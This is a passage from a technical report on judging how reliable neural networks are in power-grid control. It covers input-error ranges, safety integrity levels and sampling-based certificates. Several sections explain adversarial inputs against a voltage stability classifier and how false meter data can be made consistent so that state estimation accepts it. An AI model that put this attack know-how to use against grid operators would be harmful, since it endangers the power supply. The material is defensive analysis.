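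**Sensor noise** is the easiest input error to estimate, because manufacturers specify the accuracy of their instruments, often as a percentage of full scale. A meter with a full scale of 1,000 megawatts and an accuracy of 0.5% of full scale can be wrong by 5 megawatts. That is 5% of a 100-megawatt flow, so a range set at 0.5% of the reading would be too narrow for small flows. Other devices between the line and the control room add further errors. For a worst-case range, the engineer adds the limits, so 0.5% and 0.2% make 0.7%. To get the typical combined size of independent errors, the engineer adds the squares of their typical sizes and takes the square root, which gives 0.54% for the same figures.

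Many distributions have no strict limit, so any range will leave some errors out. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 99.73% of errors lie within three standard deviations. This may be enough for one instrument, but for 100 independent instruments the chance that at least one error falls outside its range is

1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 24%.

Widening each range to 4.2 standard deviations reduces the chance that an input falls outside the ranges to about 0.3%. A worst-case guarantee over the narrower ranges would be valid but would not apply to about a quarter of the inputs.

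Missing or late data can cause much larger errors than noise. When a reading stops arriving, software may keep the last value or insert a zero. If the flow on a line can change by 50 megawatts a minute, a value kept for four minutes can be wrong by 200 megawatts. A zero in place of 400 megawatts is far outside any reasonable range for noise, so the engineer has to treat missing readings as separate cases. With 100 instruments, there are 100 cases with one reading missing and 4,950 with two.

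**Wrong topology** means an error in the record of which equipment is connected and where. A line is either in service or out of service, so almost every value in a continuous range from 0 to 1 would represent a half-connected line, which cannot exist. Here too the engineer lists cases, such as each line in turn having the wrong status, and then applies the ranges for noise within each case. The size of the list depends on how the operator gets its data. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that in 2003 some companies updated the shared record of outages only once a day. MISO's state estimator could not reach a solution when the measurements contradicted its model, so staff could see that something was wrong. An ordinary neural network gives no such warning, because it produces an answer for any input of the right format.

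**Forecast error** is best estimated from the operator's own records. The engineer can subtract each past forecast from the actual value to get a distribution of errors, and might take the middle 99% as the range. Errors on mild days are a poor guide to storms, so the engineer should sort the records by season, weather and how far ahead the forecast was made. This leaves few extreme errors in each group, since even 1,000 winter evenings contain only ten in the outer 1%. The distribution also has to allow for shared errors, as with household forecasts. If a weather front arrives early, the forecasts for all the wind farms in its path may be wrong in the same direction.

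Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, put a range around the forecast renewable output and demand, then check whether a network's classification of the grid as stable holds across the whole range. They want to prevent a network from classifying an unstable grid as stable, because the necessary control action would then never happen.

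**Conditions absent from training** can cause a wrong output even when every reading is exact. A range of errors around a familiar input doesn't cover them, so *Robustness and Vulnerability Measurement of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Defense* (Martinsen, Kang and colleagues, 2022) studies them separately from noise. Stewart and colleagues recommend that software flag any reading outside the range seen in training, but a combination of readings can be new even when each one is ordinary. According to EPRI, Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling power stations on the day of the Iberian blackout than on any other day recorded in 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, so historical data could not have included an example. Simulations can supply some of the missing conditions, but only those that somebody thinks to include. Conditions also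 change after approval, and later supervision has to address those changes.

The size of the errors introduced by deliberate false data depends on which readings an attacker can reach and how far the attacker can alter them before another check catches the change, not on instrument accuracy.

### Ranges that include impossible states

The simplest way to combine these errors is to let every input vary by the same amount. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis do this after scaling each input to lie between 0 and 1. In their test grid, a variation of 0.05 means 10 megawatts for a load that ranges from 0 to 200 megawatts, and 15 megawatts for a wind farm that ranges from 0 to 300. The scaling is mathematically convenient, but these amounts are unrelated to how accurately anyone can measure or forecast the load or the wind farm's output.

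An equal range for every input can also include physically impossible states. Suppose demand is 500 megawatts. One generator, which can produce at most 210 megawatts, supplies 200, and the others together supply 300. If demand and the 300 megawatts can each vary by 5%, the range includes a demand of 525 with a supply of 285 from the other generators. The first generator would then have to produce 240 megawatts, 30 more than it can. A network might fail a worst-case test by giving a wrong answer for this state, although the state can never occur. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis avoid this by adding the power balance as a constraint, which excludes inputs that would push that generator beyond its limits. The network's behaviour is easier to guarantee over the smaller range that remains.

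Excluding impossible states is only safe if the network's input must obey the physical constraint. Forecasts and planned set points can be made to balance before the network receives them, but raw measurements contain separate errors and often don't balance. If three meters on the same junction are each slightly wrong, their readings may describe an impossible state, and the network will receive them anyway. For a network that takes raw measurements, the engineer should apply the constraint to the true state and then add the measurement errors.

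A range can also include both secure and insecure states. If a line's limit is 500 megawatts and its measured flow is 490, a 3% error means the true flow could be from about 475 to 505. The network may therefore be correct to change its label within this range. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis run a conventional security calculation for the input at which the label changed to check, and count the change as an error only if the network disagrees with the result. Near the limit, the safest requirement is that the network label the grid insecure whenever the range includes an insecure state, even if this causes some false alarms.

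### Attacks on a voltage stability classifier

Song, Tan and colleagues studied false inputs to a neural network used for the grid in *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*. They simulated 6,536 faults on a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid. After each fault, the network received one second of voltage readings from every bus, a total of 3,900 numbers, and predicted whether the voltage would recover. It was right in 99.5% of cases.

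The researchers then altered the readings in the 1,000 test cases by up to 20% of normal voltage. Accuracy was still 99.3% with random alterations but fell to 45.4% with alterations calculated to mislead the network.

The random alterations were almost as large as the calculated ones. The researchers drew them from a distribution so wide that about 84% of the values hit the 20% limit. The difference was in the pattern. Suppose that each of n readings affects the output by the same amount w per unit of change, and that an alteration shifts each reading up or down by ε. Random shifts mostly cancel and typically change the output by

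ε × w × √n,

while shifts that all push the output in the same direction change it by

ε × w × n.

In a simple model with n readings, deliberately chosen errors can shift the output √n times as much as random errors of the same size, or about 62 times as much for 3,900 readings. A real network is more complicated, but the calculation shows why a network with many inputs can be very reliable under random noise and still be easy to mislead on purpose. A test with random noise therefore provides almost no evidence about how the network would respond to an attack.

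The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary measurement error. Operators commonly keep voltage within 5% of its nominal value, and a 20% error in a voltage reading is four times that margin. When Song and colleagues varied the limit for one attack, they found the attack effective at 10% and 20% if it altered enough buses. They don't report the same for 1%, which is closer to the error of a working instrument.

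### How realistic the attackers are

An attacker also has to alter many readings at once. No attack reduced accuracy below 84.2% when 15 of the 39 buses were altered, but the most effective one reduced it to 45.5% when 20 were. Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control roughly half the buses.

The attacks that did the most damage are also the hardest to carry out, because they are tailored to the current readings. The attacker must intercept the full second of voltages from the whole grid, calculate the changes and pass on the false readings undetected. Universal attacks are more practical, because the attacker prepares one set of changes in advance and uses it whatever the grid is doing. One universal attack reduced accuracy to 62.8% with 20 buses and another to 50.0% with 25. Training the network on calculated false inputs protected it against the universal attacks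 but not against some of the tailored ones.

Keeping the network secret is a weak defence, because an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, design altered inputs against it, and use them on the real network. One such attack reduced accuracy to 56.7% by altering the inputs from 20 buses.

False inputs matter most when an attacker can alter measurements but can't send commands, for example by tampering with the sensors or with a communication link that carries only data. Song and colleagues consider such attacks expensive and demanding, but credible enough to plan for. Attackers with more access may not need to mislead the neural network. As Song and colleagues point out, anyone with enough access inside the control centre to change every measurement could change the network's output instead. In substations, the same field unit often reports measurements and opens circuit breakers,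 so an attacker who fully controlled 20 such units could probably cause a blackout directly.

An attacker may need far less access to mislead a demand forecaster, because temperature forecasts often come from an outside company. Song and colleagues cite earlier work on misleading a neural demand forecaster, and Stewart and colleagues list a shortage of reserves caused by false weather data among the possible consequences. In the earlier example of the too-steep forecaster, a temperature error of 2°C used up the whole reserve, and an attacker could produce that error by changing a single input. But the operator has hours to compare the temperature with a second weather service, and this check would probably do more for security than a more robust network.

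### False data that pass the checks

State estimation can expose a broken meter, but it can't detect false readings that agree with one another.

Suppose two metered lines carry 300 and 200 megawatts into a city, and a third meter measures the city's consumption as 500. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 350, the readings no longer add up. If the attacker also raises the consumption reading to 550, the readings add up again, and the estimator accepts both false values.

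The general rule is easiest to see in a simplified, linear form of state estimation. The readings z should equal Hx, where x is the state of the grid and the table of numbers H describes how each reading depends on it. The estimator finds the best estimate x̂ and checks the mismatch z − Hx̂. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate moves to x̂ + c and the mismatch becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

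the same as before. The attacker has to know H, which means knowing the grid's layout, and has to reach every meter that the change affects. But the attacker doesn't have to know the current readings, which is why Song and colleagues rate universal attacks on neural networks as equally credible.

Securing a well-chosen subset of the meters can make such an attack detectable. In the example, if the attacker can't alter the consumption meter or the meter on the first line, any change to the second line's reading will cause a mismatch. The operator must secure at least as many meters as there are independent quantities in the state, which is two in this case and often thousands on a real grid.

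A neural network that takes raw measurements bypasses the state estimator and loses even this limited check. The range for deliberate false data must then include any value that the attacker can send and the network's own software will accept.

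## How reliable the network has to be

After listing the dangerous outputs, the engineer has to decide how rare each one must be. It is best to do this before seeing any test results, because people tend to adjust the target to match what the network has achieved. On Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's nine-bus test grid, about one in 29 of the classifier's "safe" labels was wrong. A team that had spent a year on that classifier might persuade itself that this was good enough for an advisory tool. If the team had set a limit of one in 10,000 beforehand, it would have to reject the classifier or add other protection.

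A usable reliability target specifies which event to prevent, how often it would be tolerable, and how much of the prevention depends on the neural network. For chemical plants, railways and machinery, engineers derive such targets using IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998, or standards based on it. Grid operators mostly plan by other rules, which are hard to turn into a target for a single program.

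### From a hazard to an integrity level

The method starts with a hazard, such as too much pressure in a tank. Engineers estimate how often it would occur without protection and decide how often they could tolerate it. Dividing one by the other gives the required risk reduction:

risk reduction = frequency without protection / tolerable frequency

They then choose safety functions, each a specific action against the hazard, and divide the required reduction among them. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, works through an example of a tank in which a valve closes by mistake once a year and pressure builds up. The required reduction is a factor of 1,000. An electronic system that shuts off the inflow provides a factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve provides the remaining factor of 10.

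The electronic function then receives a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit dangerous failures.

| SIL | Chance of failure per use | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
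| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The limits per use apply to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and the limits per hour apply to functions that act more often or run continuously. The tank's shut-off is allowed to fail once in 100 uses, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. That level applies only to the shut-off function, not to the computer that performs it.

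The tolerable frequency is a judgement about how much harm people should accept, so it cannot be calculated. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, once in 10,000 years. No comparable figure is in general use for regional blackouts, so an operator has to choose one and justify it.

### Emergency load shedding, with and without a second protection

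Suppose a neural network monitors voltages after a fault and cuts off a few hundred megawatts of demand if it predicts that the region's voltage will collapse. Faults severe enough to cause a collapse happen once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the operator will tolerate one collapse in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. (All these figures are invented.) The required risk reduction is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200.

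If the network is the only protection, it has to reduce the risk by the full factor of 200. It can then fail in at most one case out of 200, a probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

Suppose conventional relays with their own instruments would also stop the collapse in nine cases out of ten. They reduce the risk by a factor of 10, so the network has to reduce it by a factor of only 20. The network can therefore be allowed to fail in one case out of 20, a probability of 0.05, and SIL 1 is enough.

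Multiplying the factors is only valid if the two protections fail independently. If a shared fault disables both in one case out of 100, the chance that both fail is about

0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015,

and the voltage collapses about once in 330 years instead of once in 1,000. Improving the neural network would help only a little. Even a perfect one would leave a collapse every 500 years, because of the shared fault.

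The network could also cut off customers when nothing is wrong. An unnecessary shutdown of a chemical plant is usually expensive but safe, whereas disconnecting a city is itself harmful, so the network needs a separate limit on false alarms. A limit of one every 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the range of SIL 1. A network that makes a decision every second would make 3.2 billion decisions in that time, with only one false alarm allowed. Consecutive decisions are too similar to count as separate chances to fail, but demonstrating such a low rate would still take an enormous number of tests.

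### When the network is the source of the danger

A neural network that calculates generator set points is part of the ordinary control system, not a safety function, and other protections have to catch its mistakes.

Suppose it runs every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and that bad set points could start a cascade of line failures, which the operator will tolerate once in 1,000 years. A conventional power flow check misses one bad result in 1,000. Relays and operators fail to contain one in ten of the bad results that get past the check. The network may then produce dangerous set points

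0.001 / (0.001 × 0.1) = 10 times a year,

or once in about 10,500 runs. Without the check, it may do so only once in 100 years, or once in 10.5 million runs. Adding a simple program that engineers can review line by line therefore makes the network's target a thousand times easier to meet. The calculation assumes that the check and the network don't share a fault, such as a wrong line status.

IEC 61508 also limits what an engineer may claim for ordinary control software. Unless the developers followed the standard's rules for safety systems, the engineer must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. As Lundteigen explains, when such software serves as a protection, it gets credit for at most a tenfold risk reduction, because claiming more would amount to claiming SIL 1 without doing the work it requires.

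With the check in place, the neural network may make ten errors a year, which is well within what an engineer may claim for ordinary software. The check may miss only one bad result in 100 years, so it needs SIL 1. Without the check, the neural network itself would need SIL 1.

### Why a trained network fits the standard badly

Equipment wears out at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from records and install a spare. A software fault, by contrast, is present from the first day, and every copy of the program gives the same wrong output for the same input. So running the same neural network on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a wrong prediction.

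IEC 61508 therefore controls software faults mainly through rules for writing and checking the software, which get stricter at each level. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and review and test that code. For a conventional relay, a requirement might be "disconnect 100 megawatts if the voltage stays below 85% for three seconds". A reviewer can find the code that implements it and test it at 84.9% and 85.1%.

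A trained network has no such lines. Its designers may have 100,000 simulated faults, each with the right answer, but no written rule that separates the cases. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, explains that the training data implicitly take the place of the specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace. It adds that including more training examples to fix one hazard can change how the network handles the others. India has adopted the report's text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

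Ordinary measures of test coverage are also much less useful for neural networks. A common one is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In a simple neural network, almost every line runs for every input, so one test gives nearly full coverage but shows almost nothing about whether the network handles other inputs correctly.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyze. Statistical testing could in theory handle such software, but Ladkin notes that its use for safety software is controversial.

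Programmable controllers met some of the same objections in the 1980s. Lundteigen recalls that engineers trusted hardwired relays more because software was harder to verify and its faults could stay hidden for years. Engineers eventually developed methods for using software safely, which went into the first edition of IEC 61508. The precedent is encouraging, but those engineers could at least write down what the program was supposed to do in each situation.

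### What newer documents would permit

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I. They only partly cover Class II, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The ordinary software libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

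The report also distinguishes six levels of use. The grid examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible grid use |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, can decide automatically | Emergency load shedding |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, cannot decide automatically | Diagnosing faulty sensors in that system |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can decide automatically | Deriving settings for relays |
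| B2 | Helps with development, without automatic decisions | Suggesting test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Calculating set points, which affects how often relays must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Answering questions about company policy |

Class I technology is acceptable at every level. Class II is acceptable at levels A1 to C with additional requirements, and Class III is acceptable only at level D. At levels A1 to C, the network must also have finished learning before it goes into service.

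In principle, then, a neural network could control emergency load shedding. But it would have to be Class II, which means that adequate methods for showing it is safe must already exist. TR 5469 suggests candidate methods but doesn't establish whether they are adequate for a particular network. It is also advisory and contains no requirements that a company could certify a product against.

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not suit networks that control equipment directly, because it describes AI as a store of knowledge that conventional software consults, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin's counterexample is an experimental NASA F-15 in which a neural network modified the commands to the aircraft's controls. Part of the argument is narrow, since prediction is only one example of an output in TR 5469, but the main point is sound. When a network's output directly changes control commands,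 conventional safety methods cannot be limited to the surrounding software. The description in TR 5469 therefore fits a demand forecaster well but a fast voltage controller badly.

A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. Its first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Engineers are to use it with existing standards, so they would still need IEC 61508 or something like it to set the target. The third part, a collection of examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry, *Artificial intelligence*. It is too early to rely on the draft for permission to use any particular class of network.

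### The aviation model

Aviation has the most developed approach to approving learning systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set it out in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. EASA asks for "learning assurance", evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, instead of tracing requirements to code. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data cover them. They then document the training and test whether the model performs well on new data and stays stable when its inputs change slightly.

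Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with people who oversee them. The paper does not cover Level 3, which is more advanced automation. EASA expected to restrict machine learning in components whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. In November 2025 it proposed turning the guidance into formal specifications.

A demand forecaster that advises staff would be Level 1. Software that adjusts generators while an operator supervises it might be Level 2. A voltage controller that acts faster than anyone could intervene would probably be Level 3, so the best-developed guidance doesn't cover the grid use where guidance is most needed.

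The approach would also be harder to apply to a grid than to an aircraft. An aircraft design can stay much the same for years, whereas grid operators take lines out of service for maintenance every day and keep connecting new power stations. They would have to revise the stated operating conditions, and some of the evidence, much more often.

Aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, roughly one per billion flight hours. Even they don't assign a failure rate to the software alone, but instead require its developers to work with corresponding rigor.

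### Why grid criteria do not give a failure rate

The N-1 criterion is deterministic, so it takes no account of how often components fail.

Suppose a security classifier wrongly labels the grid secure for one hour, during which the loss of one particular line would cause a blackout. If that line fails once in ten years on average, the chance that it fails in that hour is about one in 88,000. In a storm that makes failures 100 times more likely, the chance is about one in 880. The grid violates N-1 equally in both cases, so an engineer can't use that criterion alone to decide how often the classifier may make this mistake. The engineer would also need the lines' failure rates, how long the error would go unnoticed, and a tolerable frequency of blackouts.

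Planners do use probabilities when they decide how many power stations a region needs. In much of North America, the usual criterion is that supply should fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years on average. They simulate many possible years with different weather and random breakdowns, and add up the chance of a shortage on each day:

Σ Pr[demand on day d exceeds available supply] ≤ 0.1 per year.

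Dividing 0.1 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just outside the range of SIL 1. That rate is not a target for a forecaster or any other program, because the criterion covers shortages from all causes, most of which have nothing to do with software. The criterion also ignores severity, so a day with a small one-hour shortage counts as much as a day when millions of people lose power. Texas adopted a standard in 2024 that limits the length and depth of shortages as well as their frequency. A planned shortage also usually means controlled, rotating blackouts, whereas a faulty controller could cause an uncontrolled collapse.

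An operator could derive a target by adding assumptions. Suppose the operator allows the day-ahead forecaster to cause 1% of the shortages, or 0.001 days a year. Five days a year are tight enough for a bad forecast to matter, and later forecasts or imports prevent a shortage in nine cases out of ten. The forecast may then be dangerously low on

0.001 / (5 × 0.1) = 0.002

of the tight days, or one in 500. This is a reasonable target, but the 1%, the five days and the nine cases out of ten all came from the operator. If there were 20 tight days a year instead of five, the target would be one in 2,000.

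### Whether other grid software needs an integrity level

A relay has an obvious safety function. It is less clear whether forecasters, security classifiers and set-point calculators should have integrity levels too.

The main argument against requiring a SIL is that a SIL describes a function that responds to a hazard. Lundteigen's definition of functional safety leaves out systems that contribute to safety only indirectly, and a demand forecaster doesn't detect a dangerous condition or return the grid to a safe one. Operators have long used conventional forecasting and state estimation software without integrity levels, so requiring a SIL only for neural networks could keep out a network that is better than the program it would replace. And if nobody can verify the failure rate, a SIL could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies.

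The suppliers of control systems have proposed a different ranking. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation, uses NERC's categories of high, medium and low impact. Under this proposal, machine learning would be allowed to act autonomously even in the highest category, where a malfunction could cause a cascading outage. Generative AI, such as a language model, would only be allowed to advise a person who makes the decision. The suppliers argue that engineers can test machine learning because it can be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input.

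This reasoning is weak because a deterministic network can still give a wrong answer for an input that nobody tested. For example, the false readings that misled the voltage stability classifier of Song and colleagues did not depend on randomness in the network. The suppliers also sell machine-learning products, which their dividing line would allow. Government advice is more cautious. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and their partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They recommend limiting active control by AI without human involvement.

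The best argument for integrity levels is that advisory software can be essential to safety, like the alarm program that failed at FirstEnergy in 2003. Functional safety also covers control functions that must run continuously to keep a system safe, and Lundteigen gives railway signalling as an example. Much of the grid's frequency and voltage control arguably belongs in this category.

Human review doesn't catch every error. In a fictional case from the suppliers' briefing, an operator follows an AI assistant's advice and raises the limit on a vehicle-charging station. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, but the operator has no live data that would expose the mistake, and the overloaded local line disconnects.

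Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, reports that some people want only light rules where the required risk reduction is below SIL 1. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, replies that developers often feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann therefore argues that even below SIL 1, developers should manage requirements, track versions and show that the concept is valid. These steps cost far less than certification and would be sensible for any network in a control room.

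The case for a safety integrity level (SIL) is strongest when an operator relies on the software more heavily than IEC 61508 allows for ordinary programs, for which the limit is one dangerous failure in 11 years. Suppose the operator will tolerate one unnoticed insecure state in 50 years. A security classifier working alone would have to do better than the 11-year limit, so it would need SIL 1. If a conventional assessment keeps running independently and catches nine of every ten mistakes, the classifier may miss an insecure state once in five years and needs no SIL.

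## Bounding the chance of failure under random input errors

Once an engineer has set a limit, such as one wrong answer in 1,000, they have to show that the network meets it. For random input errors, they can use a sampling test, adding thousands of random errors to an input, running the network on each altered input and looking for wrong answers. Anderson and Sojoudi, who made the claim about "intolerable" sensitivity, worked out how to turn such a test into a probabilistic guarantee.

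### From a margin to a certificate

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the grid is insecure, and a security classifier gives a score of 2.1 to "insecure" and 0.4 to "secure". The margin is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, here 1.7. For any input x,

g(x) = f_right(x) − f_wrong(x).

If an input error pushes the margin below zero, the classifier picks the wrong label.

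Let the input be x₀ + e, where x₀ is the nominal input and e is a random error from a known distribution. Anderson and Sojoudi look for the largest number r that satisfies

Pr[ g(x₀ + e) ≥ r ] ≥ 1 − ε.

This is a chance constraint, a condition that only has to hold with a stated probability, here at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted failure probability. If the largest r is zero or more, the network picks the right label with at least that probability. Finding this r exactly is usually impractical, because many layers turn even simple noise into a margin with a very complicated distribution.

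Anderson and Sojoudi therefore replace the chance constraint with samples. They draw N independent errors e₁, …, e_N, run the network on each altered input, and take the smallest margin:

r̂ = min g(x₀ + eⱼ).

If r̂ is zero or more, the network passed every sample and receives a certificate. Control engineers call this approach scenario optimisation. It often involves solving a large optimisation problem, but here the solution is just the smallest sampled margin.

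A bad network can still pass by luck. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that the chance of a wrong certificate is at most δ if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1).

Here δ is a probability, not the input error it stood for earlier. It is an upper limit on the chance that a bad network, one with a failure probability above ε, passes the test. It is not the chance that a passing network is bad, which also depends on how many bad networks people test. If a company tests 1,000 bad networks with δ = 0.00001, there is up to a 1% chance that at least one passes.

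### How many samples

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem requires 25,026 samples. A more direct argument needs fewer than half as many. If the true failure probability is above ε, each sample passes with a probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that all N pass is below (1 − ε)^N. It is therefore enough that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ,

which requires 11,508 samples. The theorem's number is higher because it comes from a convenient general formula for scenario problems. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the exact expression for problems with one unknown, and with no failures allowed it reduces to the direct bound.

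The table applies both formulas to some of the targets from earlier examples, with δ = 0.00001 throughout.

| Permitted failures | Samples by the theorem | Samples by the direct bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (load shedding, with relays as a second protection) | 501 | 225 |
| 1 in 200 (load shedding alone) | 5,006 | 2,297 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,026 | 11,508 |
| 1 in 10.5 million (set points without a power flow check) | 263 million | 121 million |
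| 10⁻⁷ per hour, one decision every four seconds | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |

The last row uses the upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, which is 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. A network that decides every four seconds makes 900 decisions an hour, so ε is 10⁻⁷ / 900, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 900 is valid even if consecutive decisions are related, because the expected number of failures in an hour is the sum of the individual probabilities. A computer that runs the network a million times a second would finish 10¹¹ samples in a little over a day.

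The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many layers or inputs the network has, because the test uses only the network's outputs. This makes sampling practical for networks that are too large to verify by mathematical proof.

The test can also allow some failures. The exact expression for up to k failures is

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 11,508 samples to about 14,200. The engineer has to fix k and N before the test, since anyone who keeps adding samples until the network passes has given it extra chances.

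### The experiment with handwritten digits

Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method in 2020 on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, not on grid data. They changed every pixel independently by a random amount between −α and α, and searched for the largest radius α at which the network still passed. They averaged the results over ten images. The table gives the radii for the largest network whose activation function replaces negative values with zero.

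| Method | Radius | Guarantee at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.569 | With 99.999% confidence, at most one random change in 1,000 causes the error |
| PROVEN | 0.0129 | At most one random change in 1,000 causes the error |
| Worst case | 0.0096 | No change causes the error |

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the earlier method, starts with a linear function that lies below the margin for every input in the range, then calculates how likely that function is to stay positive. The resulting bound holds with certainty, with no δ, but it only covers noise that is normally distributed or independent from one input to the next. The linear function also tends to lie further below the true margin as the network gets deeper. The method therefore remains almost as pessimistic as worst-case analysis, and for large networks it improved on the worst-case radius by at most 32.8%.

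Anderson and Sojoudi tested this explanation on linear classifiers, for which the linear function is exact, and the gap shrank as expected. With 50 inputs and ε = 0.001, sampling gave a radius of 0.374 and PROVEN gave 0.224.

The sampling radius is 44 times PROVEN's and 59 times the worst-case radius, but that doesn't make the network 59 times safer. Pixels usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so changing each one by up to 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. All ten digits then look the same, and any classifier must be wrong for at least nine of them, so no network could have a worst-case guarantee at a radius of 0.569. Random changes almost never produce the grey square, because they push some pixels towards grey and others away from it.

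The earlier model, in which every input affects the output equally, gives a rough estimate of the difference. With 784 pixels that each shift the margin by w per unit of change, the worst possible change lowers the margin by 784wα. Random changes lower it by more than 50wα only about once in 1,000 times. The network can therefore tolerate random changes with a radius about 784/50 ≈ 16 times the worst-case radius. The rest of the factor of 59 probably comes from the network's nonlinearity and from the worst-case proof, which finds a safe radius but not the largest one.

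Anderson and Sojoudi tested the sampling certificates on more than 48,000 new samples around one image, and the certificates held. For the largest network at ε = 0.001, none of the samples caused the error.

### What one certificate covers

Each certificate covers one nominal input, which for a grid is its state at one moment. The state changes constantly, but an operator could repeat the test for each new state, since 11,508 runs of a small network take at most seconds. However, the operator never knows the true state exactly, so the test has to start from a measured input that already contains an error.

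Alternatively, the engineer can draw a random past state for each sample and add a random error to it. One test then covers all of normal operation, but ε bounds only the average failure probability across states. A network that is wrong in every state during four particular hours of the year has a failure probability of about 0.0005, so it could pass a test with ε = 0.001 even if those hours fall during the worst storm of the year.

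A certificate for large errors also doesn't necessarily cover smaller ones. In the digit experiment, changes of at most half the maximum size make up only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the range, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Even if the network failed on all of them, the test would almost certainly not detect it. Smaller errors are usually less harmful, but the certificate doesn't prove this. An engineer who expects measurement errors of 1% should test with errors of 1% as well as 5%.

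The digit certificates also cover only one wrong label, which Anderson and Sojoudi chose at random for each image. If each of the nine wrong digits has a chance of at most 0.001, the total chance of a wrong answer could be as high as 0.009. Counting any wrong label as a failure solves this problem without extra runs, and the problem doesn't arise for a classifier with only the labels "secure" and "insecure".

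To find the largest radius, the algorithm repeatedly tries a radius, draws new samples, and moves up or down depending on the result. Each step is another chance for a bad radius to pass by luck, and Anderson and Sojoudi don't correct for this. The omission hardly matters in their experiment, because with 20 steps and δ = 0.00001 the total chance of a wrong result is at most one in 5,000. With δ = 0.05, a search of the same length could be more likely than not to give a wrong certificate. Dividing δ by the number of steps fixes the problem with a modest increase in samples. For 20 steps and δ = 0.00001, it raises the direct bound from 11,508 samples per step to about 14,500.

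### Certifying a set of outputs

A set-point calculator produces numbers instead of labels, and an operator may want to know where those numbers will fall as well as whether they are safe. Anderson and Sojoudi cover both in their companion method. It looks for a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that contains all the sampled outputs, and prefers shapes that stay well inside the safe region. If p numbers describe the shape, the requirement becomes

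N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

The example is a small network with two outputs. The ellipse has a fixed form, so three numbers describe it, two for the centre and one for the size. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this takes 291 samples. For 50 generators and ε = 0.001, the same kind of shape would need 51 numbers and about 125,000 samples.

Locating the outputs and checking their safety together can certify a network that would fail if the two steps were done separately. In a second example, every possible output is safe, but the smallest circle around the sampled outputs extends into the unsafe region. Finding that circle first and then checking it would lead to the wrong conclusion that the network might be unsafe. The joint method picks a slightly larger circle that stays inside the safe region, and certifies the network.

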